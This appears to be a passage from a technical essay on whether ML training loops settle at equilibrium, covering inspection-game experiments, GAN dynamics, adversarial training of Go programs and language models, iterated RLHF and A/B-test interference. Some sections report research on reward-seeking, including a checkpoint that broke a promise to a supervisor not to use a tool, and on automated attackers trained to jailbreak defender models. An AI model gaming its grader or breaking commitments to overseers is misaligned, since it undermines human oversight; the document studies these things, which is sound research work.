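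Inspectors checked less when the fine was high, as the theory predicts, but the drop was much smaller than predicted, and theft fell too. A preliminary analysis in Rauhut (2006), *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, found that theft fell by an average of 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. The theory predicted no change in theft and a 63-point drop in inspection.

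The participants responded only loosely to their incentives. With the high fine, theft loses money on average once the inspection rate exceeds 20%. Inspection rates were well above that, but a third or more of the potential thieves still stole. With the low fine, theft was profitable at the observed inspection rates, yet more than a quarter of the potential thieves did not steal.

Rauhut and Junker compared this behavior with that of simulated players who kept a running average of what their opponents had done. When these players always chose the more profitable option, theft and inspection oscillated widely around the equilibrium, and their long-run averages matched the prediction. Adding a little randomness quickly damped the oscillations. When chance and profit had about equal weight in each decision, the simulated rates resembled those in the laboratory, and higher fines reduced theft.

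Changing the inspectors' rewards instead gives similarly mixed results. In an experiment with 200 people, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) found that larger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as predicted. The larger rewards also increased inspection, which should not have changed at equilibrium. People responded to their opponents' incentives, as the theory requires, but also to their own.

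The effect of a fine also depends on who collects it. If the inspector does, doubling the fine also makes catching a violator more valuable to the inspector, and the equilibrium violation rate falls. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) studied an inspection game in which standard theory does predict that fines deter violations, and fines deterred them in the experiment.

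Enforcers may even respond in the opposite direction. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, ran a one-off game with 675 people in groups of three. One member could take money meant for a charity, and another paid for a chance of detection between 25% and 85%. The enforcer earned nothing for catching the taker, so this was not the classic inspection game. Enforcers bought more detection at higher sanctions when a participant had chosen the sanction, but detection did not vary with the sanction when a computer had drawn it at random. The evidence at high sanctions is thin, since only 11 of the 77 groups in which different people set the sanction and the detection had either of the two highest sanctions.

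The potential takers didn't anticipate any of this. On average, they estimated about the same chance of detection at every sanction level, although they took less when the sanction was higher. About a third expected more detection at higher sanctions, and about another third expected less. An equilibrium forecast would have failed here because the enforcers' aims differed from the textbook inspector's and the takers did not work out what the enforcers would do.

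These experiments are a reason to check how strongly an opponent responds, but they don't show how trained models would behave. The Leipzig participants had 15 rounds at each fine, whereas training can adjust an adversary thousands of times toward whatever earns it more reward.

### The same calculation with continuous choices

Most training settings can vary by degrees, so a second example lets both players choose any number. One player picks x to minimise the following expression, and the other picks y to maximise it:

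xy + ax − by + (c/2)x² − (c/2)y²

The first term is what they fight over. The settings a and b shift the incentives of x and y, and c, which must be positive for now, pulls each player back toward zero, much as a KL penalty pulls a policy back toward its reference. Each player stops moving when the slope in its own direction is zero:

y + a + cx = 0

x − b − cy = 0

If y is frozen, only the first equation applies. It gives x = −(y + a)/c, so raising a by 1 moves x by −1/c. With c = 0.1, that is −10.

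If y can adapt, both equations must hold. The second gives y = (x − b)/c, and substituting this into the first gives

x = (b − ac) / (1 + c²)

y = −(a + bc) / (1 + c²)

Raising a by 1 now moves x by −c/(1 + c²), which is −0.099, and y by −1/(1 + c²), which is −0.99. The forecast with y frozen has the right sign but is about 100 times too large, because it leaves out the fall in y, which cancels nearly all of the extra pressure on x.

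Changing b, which appears only in the opponent's equation, is a far more effective way to move x. Raising b by 1 moves x by 0.99 once x and y have both adapted, but it would not move x at all if y were frozen. A team that tests changes against a frozen opponent could therefore reject the change to b and adopt one that has little effect once the opponent adapts.

### Circling the equilibrium

The calculation assumes that the players reach the equilibrium. Without the pull toward zero, they may not. Set c = 0, so that the equilibrium is at x = b and y = −a, and write u and v for the distances of x and y from it. If both players follow their own slopes at the same time, u changes at the rate −v and v at the rate u. The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes at the rate

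2u(−v) + 2v(u) = 0

With continuous updates, the players' distance from the equilibrium never changes, so they circle it forever. Real training moves in discrete steps, which push the players outward. With step size η, each simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². At a step size of 0.1, a full circle takes about 63 updates and ends 37% further from the equilibrium than it began.

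A positive c turns the circle into an inward spiral if the step size η is less than 2c/(1 + c²). With c = 0.1, any step size above about 0.2 still sends the players outward.

Machine-learning researchers encountered this problem in generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network generates images, and another is trained to tell them from real ones. In 2018 Lars Mescheder, Andreas Geiger and Sebastian Nowozin used an example with one parameter per network to show that such training can circle its equilibrium without settling, and that suitable regularisation can make it converge. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) likens its method for language models to these networks. The method freezes the defender while the attacker trains for a set number of steps, then freezes the attacker while the defender trains. In the example with c = 0, taking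 turns with moderate steps stops the outward spiral, but the players still circle the equilibrium.

Circling makes individual checkpoints misleading. The average over a full circle equals the equilibrium, but the difference between two checkpoints may depend mostly on when they were saved. An engineer who changes a setting and compares one checkpoint from before the change with one from after could see a large effect in either direction even though the equilibrium has hardly moved.

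The inspection game can cycle too, and chance can then decide the outcome. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models populations whose members copy successful strategies. Without random fluctuations, violation and inspection rates cycle around the equilibrium. In a finite population, fluctuations eventually eliminate one of the strategies permanently, and high penalties make violators more likely to die out. The penalty then does reduce crime, although it has no effect on crime in the equilibrium calculation. Both light and heavy penalties suppress crime better than intermediate ones.

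### Go programs against newly trained adversaries

The board game Go provides the clearest measurements of how well a defence works against a frozen opponent and against an adapting one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained only to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against it when it played at a superhuman setting, but they lost to human amateurs.

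KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from these games to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the defended program never lost to the original adversary. When they trained that adversary further against the defended program, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence, its win rate rose to 92%. The developer added positions from two newer adversaries in February 2024, but another new adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

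Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race, in each round training the defender against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved defender. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already faced. But the adversary from the last round, trained with 26% as much compute as the defender, won 42% of games against it at the deepest search setting. A separate adversary that had never met the intermediate defenders, trained with less than 5% as much compute as the defender, won 81% at a shallower setting. Its win rate fell to 4% at eight times that search depth, so the defence did provide some protection.

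Defenders generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and adversaries beat all the earlier defenders, so the loop was not circling. Tseng and colleagues attribute the defenders' continued success against earlier adversaries to their training data, which still included games from every previous round. The loop had not reached equilibrium either, because an equilibrium player that alternates colours would not lose most of its games to any opponent.

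The ninth adversary beat the defenders from rounds five, six and eight, even though the adversaries trained in those rounds had done relatively poorly against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those earlier adversaries had become stuck during training. A team that stopped after one of those rounds might have wrongly concluded that the loop had settled and the defender was robust.

To measure what a change does after the opponent has adapted, a team has to train new adversaries against both the old and the new system, with equal effort, and compare how well they do. Attacks can fail because the adversary is weak or because the defender is strong, so an undertrained adversary can make a system look more robust than it is. Teams may be tempted to undertrain the adversary because finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

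### Attackers and defenders trained together

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for training both sides together. An attacker writes prompts, a defender answers them, and a reward model scores each answer between −1 and 1, with a bare refusal scoring zero. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium every answer the defender gives to any prompt scores at least zero and so counts as safe.

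The defender could always refuse, so at equilibrium its average score can't be below zero. If some prompt led to an answer with a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the two would not be in equilibrium. Freezing either side removes the guarantee, as Liu and colleagues note, because a defender trained against a fixed set of attacks need not be safe against others.

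The guarantee covers only safety as scored by the reward model, and it holds only at an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to reach in practice. Their training also differs from the game in the proof. A single model plays both roles, so updating the attacker also changes the defender, and the training adds rewards for answers in a fixed format and for prompts that keep their original intent.

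They tested the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An attacker trained against a fixed defender converged on a few themes, while training both sides produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied. For models that had already been through RLHF, attack success rates fell by up to 95% across 14 safety benchmarks. This is a large improvement, but a fixed benchmark cannot adapt to the defender, and the Go programs also did very well against attacks they had seen.

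In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried the approach on a much larger scale. They trained an attacker against a varied population of defenders that were learning at the same time, using about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Training against a population keeps the attacker from specialising in one defender's quirks. The attacker's success rate against a given defender depended on both sides' learning, because the attacker changed its strategies while the defender improved.

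OpenAI's models show the same pattern as Go. The company had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2, but GPT-Red still found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and more of them than human testers did. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model to date against instructions planted in what it reads. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved", and expect each stronger defender to help train a stronger attacker.

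Both projects show that training against an adapting opponent can make a model much harder to attack. These results are consistent with the inspection game, where a higher fine fails because it doesn't change the inspector's incentives or abilities. Adversarial training gives the defender new abilities, so its effect can last. The game is a better guide when a team changes only the size of a reward or penalty and both sides have stopped improving.

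### When the opponent cancels less of the change

Strong regularisation limits how far an opponent can move. In the continuous example, if c is 1 instead of 0.1, the forecast with the opponent frozen is −1 and the settled effect is −0.5. At c = 3 the forecast is −0.33 and the settled effect is −0.30, so a test against a frozen opponent would be nearly right.

The inspection game behaves similarly if both players are policies with a KL penalty. Suppose each starts from a reference policy that chooses at random. By the formula for the optimal policy, the equilibrium then satisfies

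log(s / (1 − s)) = (1 − 4i) / β

log(i / (1 − i)) = (5s − 1) / β

Doubling the fine replaces the 4 with an 8, with these effects on the violation rate:

| β | Fine of 4 | Fine of 8, inspection frozen | Fine of 8, inspection adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0% | 16% |
| 1 | 24% | 3% | 11% |

Adaptation cancels almost all of the fine's effect when the penalty is weak, but the fine still cuts violations by more than half when the penalty is strong. This resembles what Rauhut and Junker found, because a KL penalty toward random choice makes a player respond loosely to its incentives, as their participants did.

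A change can have a large temporary effect only if the opponent learns very slowly. In the continuous example with c = 0.1, suppose a rises by 1 and both players then follow their slopes in small steps. If they learn at the same speed, x falls by at most 0.95. If y learns a hundredth as fast as x, x falls by 5.5 before rising again, and if y learns a thousandth as fast, x falls by 8.3. In every case x settles 0.099 below where it began. A change could therefore look successful throughout a training run, but its effect could fade after release, when attackers have had months to adjust.

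Finally, the two sides may not be fully opposed. GPT-Red's defenders also earn reward for completing the user's task, and the attacker earns nothing for an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise. To see how much the degree of opposition matters, let y maximise kxy − by − (c/2)y² while x's objective stays the same. Here k = 1 is the original contest, k = 0 means that y doesn't care about x, and a negative k means that they partly want the same thing. Raising a by 1 then moves x by

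−c / (k + c²)

With c = 0.1, halving the opposition to k = 0.5 only changes the effect on x from −0.099 to −0.196. Even at k = 0.1, the effect is −0.91, less than a tenth of the frozen forecast of −10. That forecast is exactly right only at k = 0. If the players' aims are slightly shared, with k = −0.005, the other player's response reinforces the change, and x moves by −20.

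## Whether training loops settle, and where

Parts of a training loop with opposing goals can circle an equilibrium forever, but a loop can also fail to settle when no part gains from another's loss. Predicting the effect of a change by comparing resting points therefore works only if the loop settles both before and after the change, and if the change is the only reason the two resting points differ. Neither condition is certain when developers keep retraining a policy and a reward model, each on data the other has shaped.

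### Retraining on data that the model has shaped

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on its own records, the model therefore learns partly from the effects of its earlier forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse this situation and call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives back the same model. Wolf and colleagues apply the definition to iterated RLHF, where a reward model is stable if developers train a policy against it, collect preferences on that policy's responses, refit the reward model, and get the same one back.

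Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

sensitivity < curvature / smoothness

Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. Curvature is the lowest rate at which the slope of the loss changes with the parameters, and it must be above zero. Smoothness is the highest rate at which that slope can change with either the parameters or the data. A loop that breaks the condition may still settle, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

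Suppose a reward model predicts the share q of raters who will approve of answers that open with a summary. A higher prediction makes the policy write more of these openings, and raters come to like them as they become familiar, so the share who actually approve is 0.3 + 0.5q. Starting from a prediction of 30%, successive refits give 45%, 52.5% and about 56%. Each refit halves the remaining distance to 60%, where the loop settles. For squared error, curvature and smoothness are equal, so the condition is just that the sensitivity, here 0.5, is below 1.

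The stable point need not be the best one, even by the reward model's own measure, which is the average squared difference between its prediction and each rater's verdict, counted as 1 or 0. This error is 0.24 at the stable point. If the developers fixed the prediction at 100%, actual approval would rise to 80% and the error would fall to 0.20, because raters who mostly agree are easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this solution because it treats the latest data as given, much as ordinary policy training leaves out the steering term. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the data that result from its own use, and prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model. Neither stability nor optimality implies that the answers are good, since the optimal reward model here gets its low error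 by changing the raters' tastes.

### An equilibrium that the loop does not reach

The earlier answer-length example shows that a loop can have an equilibrium and still fail to reach it. In that example, y is the answer length in hundreds of words and w is the score per hundred words. Refitting gives w = 4 − y, and the policy does best at y = 5w. If both parts adjust in small steps, the loop settles at 333 words, with w at 0.67.

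Now let the developers train each part fully before they update the other. Each refit then gives

new w = 4 − 5 · (old w)

If w starts at 0.7, very close to equilibrium, it moves to 0.5, then 1.5, then −3.5. Every round multiplies the gap from equilibrium by five and flips its sign. Since an answer can't have fewer than zero words, the loop ends up alternating between empty answers and answers of 2,000 words.

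The developers could make this loop settle in two ways. The first is to make the penalty for departing from the reference policy ten times heavier, so that the policy does best at y = w/2. From the same start, w then moves to 3.65, 2.18, 2.91 and 2.54, and it settles at 2.67 with answers of 133 words. The second is to keep the light penalty and let each refit move w only a quarter of the way to its new value. The distance between w and its equilibrium value then halves each round, and answers settle at 333 words. Raters would prefer 200 words to either result.

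The heavier penalty changes the resting point, whereas the partial refit only lets the loop reach the existing one. The loop that swings between extremes and the loop with partial refits have the same equations at rest, so a team can't tell from those equations alone whether its loop will settle. The team also needs to know how far each part moves between updates of the other.

Later guarantees have similar conditions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) proves convergence for policies that change their own environment, provided that the objective is regularised and the environment doesn't react too strongly. For iterated RLHF, Wolf and colleagues expect the sensitivity condition to fail in general, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. Their KL penalty has a weight of only 0.0001, so it would do little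 to prevent this at the optimum. Real policies stop well short of that optimum, so the theory doesn't establish whether iterated RLHF converges in practice.

Shi and colleagues liken their loop without human labels to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two sets of estimates and converges under certain conditions. They still added safeguards, because the policy could deteriorate within a round and wrong labels could distort the reward model. One pass through their data updated the policy, then the reward model, then the policy again. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval-2, a test of chat ability, rose from 23% to 38% and then to 54%. The loop had not settled, because the win rate was still rising quickly.

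### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

The experiments of Wolf and colleagues are a more direct test. In each of the four rounds, they collected the gold model's preferences on 1,000 instructions. They trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these preferences, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran every configuration with eight random seeds except one, which had four.

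In the first round, training against the reward model pushed the policy's gold score below zero once its KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, with the policy restarted each time, the gold score stayed positive at such distances for every method the developers used to combine the preference data. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also shrank over the rounds. Gains became small after about three rounds, but some over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

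This gives some support for treating such a loop as settled, but the evidence of levelling off comes mainly from the last of only four rounds. The average scores also hide some disagreement between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two scores, and in every round the two distributions moved apart again at high KL.

Training each reward model on all the preferences so far gave the best results, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Pooling the preferences adds data, but it also slows the reward model's response to the latest policy, like the partial refit in the length example. A configuration that sampled from every round but kept the total amount of data constant did only slightly better than using the latest batch alone, so the extra data seems to matter more than the slower response. Averaging small reward models from different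 rounds brought no clear gain over using the newest one. At 160 million parameters, an ensemble of reward models came close to the results of pooling.

The policy's starting point in each round had a larger effect on whether the loop recovered from early mistakes. Wolf and colleagues compared two loops that both sampled preferences from every round. When the policy restarted from the original fine-tuned model, it improved with every round. When it continued from the latest version, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy, which left the policy with too little variety to learn from.

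They also tried starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. This steadily improved the average score but didn't help the seeds with the worst over-optimisation recover. They suspect it might match or overtake a full restart after more rounds, especially with a larger reward model. Four rounds are too few to tell whether a loop is permanently stuck or recovering slowly.

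### When the resting point depends on history

If a loop can settle in more than one place, two settled runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the setting an engineer changed. In a variant of the headers example, raters grow fonder of whatever style they see most, so the score gap in favour of headers is 3(s − 0.5), where s is the share of answers with headers. Each round, the policy trains from a reference policy that uses headers half the time, with a KL weight of 0.5. This loop can settle with headers in 93% of answers or in 7%.

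Suppose a team's loop has settled with headers in 93% of answers. The team then subtracts a full point from the score of each answer with headers, and the share falls below 1%. Removing the penalty later restores the original settings, but the share rises only to 7% because the raters have got used to plain answers.

Comparing runs can be badly misleading here. With a penalty of only 0.1, the two resting points are 90% and 5%. An analyst who compared a run at 93% without the penalty to a run at 5% with it would attribute an 88-point drop to the penalty, but within either run, adding the penalty lowers the share by two or three points. The causal ordering graph doesn't help, because its guarantee requires each cluster of equations to have exactly one solution. Hammond and colleagues' approach of giving one answer per equilibrium still works, as long as the team knows which equilibrium its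 loop is in and the change is too small to push it out.

In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, earlier rounds affected later ones through the policy's weights. Restarting the policy removes that effect, but raters keep their habits and a pooled dataset still contains responses from every earlier policy, so a change made in round two can affect the reward model in round ten.

Chance can also affect where a loop ends up. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter chat model for 600 steps on questions that were mostly about the model itself. The model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, and the rating served as the reward. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with 30 random seeds for each of two ways of asking for the rating. The trained models differed widely. Some claimed humanlike feelings,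 some wrote hyphenated nonsense, and one praised its own drafts as worth full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is an extreme case because no outside judgment corrected the ratings. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, a fixed gold model supplied fresh preferences every round, which gave different runs a common target.

### Pauses and late collapses

Even when the parts of a training loop share a goal, performance can improve at first and then drop sharply, so early results can be misleading. A language agent consists of a model and a harness, the program around the model that organises its work. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to do household tasks in a text-based simulator and another to write its harness, updating them in turn. The success rate rose from 83% to 90.5% after one stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%.

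Wu and colleagues looked for the cause by recombining saved versions:

| Task model | Without harness | With the same saved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later version | 48.0% | 31.0% |

With the harness held fixed, success fell by 47.5 points. The task model's own decline accounts for 34.5 of them, and the other 13 come from the harness suiting the later version less well. In one task, the later model cleaned a sponge and put it on a cart in 14 turns without the harness. With the harness, the model ran out of turns because a bug kept the harness from registering that the sponge was clean, so the harness kept sending the model back. The diagnosis covers a single run. Wu and colleagues' method, which trains both models on the same task attempts and coordinates their updates, reached 97%.

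Progress can also stop for a while and then resume. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows an agent learning to find cheese in a simple environment. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first learned to move up and left at random, then to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Its shortfall from the best possible reward fell in steps with plateaus between them, and someone who saw only one plateau could have thought training had settled there.

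### Training that stops before it settles

Large runs may end long before they reach a resting point. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) says that current reinforcement learning covers about a million environments and that big runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that, across 13 models and 10 training algorithms, the dominant part of the parameter update evolves linearly throughout training. Extrapolating the final update from a short early stretch sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. This linearity makes it easier to forecast where a run is heading, but it also suggests that these runs were not close to a resting point, because a run approaching one should slow down.

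When training stops early, the result depends on which behaviors training has reinforced most by then. In December 2026, Apollo Research published a framework by Teun van der Weij and co-authors that describes these reinforcement pressures quantitatively. A separate piece, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, where the AI infers what the grader rewards and does that.

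A simple count shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either by a trick that works only there, which the model tries in 1% of attempts, or by a general reward-seeking strategy, which it tries in 0.01%. With a million attempts in one environment, training reinforces the trick 10,000 times and the general strategy 100 times. This is the "rich-get-richer" pattern that Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates. If the team spreads the million attempts evenly over 1,000 environments, training reinforces each trick only 10 times but the general strategy still 100 times.

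In this count, the general strategy overtakes the tricks once there are more than 100 environments. If it started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate. The boundary where it begins to dominate is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

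The equilibrium formula instead predicts that if the trick and the general strategy earn the same reward, the optimal KL-penalised policy keeps them in their original ratio of 100 to 1, however many environments there are. Two runs with the same reward and the same optimum could therefore produce models that succeed for different reasons, depending on the mix of training tasks and when the team stopped training.

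In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tracked reward-seeking across four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite, and for the other they reversed the preferences. The more the copies' coding styles differ in the direction of their graders' preferences, the more reward-seeking the checkpoint is. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model might have adopted the style because it assumed users wanted it too.

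On average over 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed on the other two. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

In one test of honesty, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. After training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. After training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Switching the documents therefore changed the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 points late in it. A team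 that measured the effect only on the early checkpoint would have underestimated the later effect by a factor of about five.

Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or recalling more of them because they reason for longer, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the change. The pattern may still be specific to this run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the comparison on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

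### How to check whether a loop has settled

The most useful check is to continue the loop unchanged for as many rounds as the team intends to run the edited version. If the quantity of interest drifts by as much as the effect the team hopes to measure, the loop hasn't settled for that purpose. The unchanged run is still useful as a control, because the difference between it and an edited run from the same checkpoint measures the edit's effect after that many rounds, whether or not either loop has settled.

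The sizes of successive changes also help to estimate where a loop will settle. If a score rises by 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 in three rounds, each change is half the one before, and about 0.10 remains. In general, if each change is q times the previous one, the remaining change is the latest one multiplied by q / (1 − q). At q = 0.9 that is nine times the latest change, so a loop can look almost flat and still have much of its change ahead. If the changes grow, or alternate in direction without shrinking, the loop isn't settling. Noise makes q hard to estimate from three or four rounds, and the method would fail if the score moved in steps with flat stretches between them.

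To test for performative stability, a team can refit the reward model twice, once on fresh preferences for the current policy's responses and once on the old data with a new random seed. The team then scores the same set of responses with both versions. If the fresh data changes the scores no more than the new seed does, the reward model is close to stable. The team can find which part is still changing by recombining saved policies and reward models, as Wu and colleagues did with task models and harnesses.

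None of these checks rules out a second resting point. To test for one, the team has to start the loop from at least two places, such as the original fine-tuned model and the latest policy, and see whether the runs settle at the same point. It can also apply an edit, wait, remove it, and check whether the loop returns to where it was. Plotting each seed separately is important because an average can rise steadily while some runs stay stuck. The logs should include entropy and a trusted score as well as the proxy reward, which may look good even when the policy can no longer recover.

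Policy training against a frozen reward model is the easiest case. A team can treat a feature as settled if it stays level when the run is continued for a long time with nothing changed, but it has settled at the level the run reached, which may be well below the KL optimum. An iterated loop has plausibly settled after three or four rounds if it restarts the policy each round, pools its preference data and gets its labels from a stable outside source. Only one small-scale study supports this, so a larger loop needs its own continuation run. Loops that carry the latest policy forward, or in which a model supplies its own reward, need runs from several starting points before their equilibria are compared. For a long reinforcement-learning run that ends on a fixed budget, forecasters should specify the starting checkpoint and the number of steps the forecast covers.

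## Testing one change while users and raters feed the loop

Most teams decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test rather than rerunning the whole loop. They give the new version to a random set of users, leave the old version with the rest, and compare the two groups while the system keeps running. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but each version can still affect the other's group if both learn from the same records or the same raters judge both. The test predicts the effect of a full launch only if each version already works with the data, users and raters it would have if it served everyone.

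### Two versions that learn from shared data

Recommendation systems retrain continually on what users do. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) describes a platform that ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predicted chance that the user finishes the video and the predicted watching time. Suppose the company gives some users a new version that puts more weight on watching time. Those users see more long videos, their records go into the shared training data, and the retrained predictions change what both groups see. The company wants to know the global treatment effect, which is the average result if everyone had the new version minus the average if nobody did. Each of those situations would produce different training data from the test, which mixes records from both groups.

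The headers loop gives a sense of how large the error can be. There, subtracting 0.5 from the score of every answer with headers cut the share of such answers from 73% to 58% once the raters had adapted. Now suppose the team tests this penalty on part of its traffic, while one reward model learns from raters who see answers from both groups. The raters now react to the share of headers over all answers, and the loop settles at these values:

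| Traffic with the penalty | Headers without the penalty | Headers with the penalty | Difference between groups | Headers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | – | – | 73% |
| 10% | 74% | 51% | 23 points | 71% |
| 50% | 76% | 54% | 22 points | 65% |
| 90% | 78% | 57% | 21 points | 59% |
| All | – | 58% | – | 58% |

At an even split, the header rates in both groups are biased. The penalty makes headers rarer, so the raters mind them less, and the group without the penalty gets more headers than before the test. That group's headers keep the raters weary, so the penalised group gets fewer than it would after a full launch. The test shows a drop of 22 points, but a launch would produce a drop of 15. Running the test longer would not help, because these are already the settled values. Both groups train against the same adapted reward model, so subtracting one group's rate from the other's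 removes nearly all of the adaptation and leaves a figure close to the 23-point effect with the rest of the loop held fixed.

A large commercial recommender system shows signs of such contamination. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied a test that promoted recently published content in some countries. Users in countries without the promotion also turned to recent content, and more so where their tastes overlapped with those of users in the promoted countries. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation between countries is not rigorous proof.

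In the headers loop, adaptation works against the change, so the test exaggerates its effect. Adaptation can also reinforce a change, in which case a small test misses part of the benefit. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a redesign of thumbnails at the games platform Roblox. Tests before launch found no significant effect, but analyses after launch found an improvement. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, but suggest as a plausible explanation that creators had by then updated their thumbnails to suit the new format. They define the effect of a launch as the difference between two settled states, one under each version. This assumes both states are performatively stable.

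### Reweighting the shared records

Si's remedy is to train on all the data but give some records more weight than others. A second model uses a record's features to estimate the probability that it came from the new version's group. In the new version's training, the record's weight is that probability divided by the new version's share of traffic.

Suppose each version gets half the traffic, and long videos make up 60% of what the new version shows and 40% of what the old one shows. Half of the pooled records are then for long videos. A long-video record has a 60% chance of coming from the new version, so its weight is that chance divided by the new version's share of traffic, 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A short-video record gets 0.8. With these weights, long videos make up 60% of the new version's training data, matching what it shows. Training each version only on its own records would restore the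 same mix but discard half the data. Si proves that the probability weights have the lowest variance of all weightings that restore the mix. In this example, the weighted data have an effective sample size of about 96% of the full data.

Si tried the method in simulated tests with 1.28 million users each, comparing two weights on the predicted chance of finishing a video. The table gives the average error, over 100 tests, in the estimated effect on the share of short videos. The standard deviation between tests is in brackets, and both figures are in percentage points. The last column comes from tests in which the two versions were identical, so a sound method would produce a significant difference in only 5% of them.

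| Training data | Half of users on new version | One in five on new version | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled and weighted | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.4) | 45% |
| Separate for each version | −0.3 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.0) | 94% |
| Pooled | 1.8 (0.2) | 1.7 (0.2) | 4% |
| No retraining during the test | 1.1 (0.1) | 1.3 (0.1) | 6% |

Weighting had the smallest average error, even though the second model could barely predict which group a record came from. Keeping the data separate worked about as well on average when the split was even, but badly when the new version's model had only a fifth of the data.

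The false alarms are a serious problem for both methods. The usual significance test treats each user as a separate data point, and with so many users the estimated error is only about 0.1 points. But all the users of one version depend on a single trained model, and two models trained separately will differ by chance. On the other two measures, weighting produced false alarms in only 9% and 11% of tests, while separate data still produced them in 60% or more.

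Weighting also assumes that a person's reaction depends only on the item they see, not on what the other group has been shown. This assumption fails in the headers loop, where the raters' weariness already affects their judgments, so no reweighting of the answers can remove it.

### When the worse version wins

Misestimating the size of an effect matters less if the test still picks the better version. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when a test will do so, using simple algorithms that repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality. A greedy algorithm always takes the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, so its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of users.

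When two algorithms share data in a test, the one that explores gives the greedy one information it lacks. The greedy algorithm's expected losses then stay below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's losses keep growing because of its experiments. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, which would do much worse if the company launched it to everyone. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test still ranks the two correctly. A language model that gives a narrow range of answers might similarly benefit from preferences collected on a rival's more varied answers, though Li and colleagues did not study language models.

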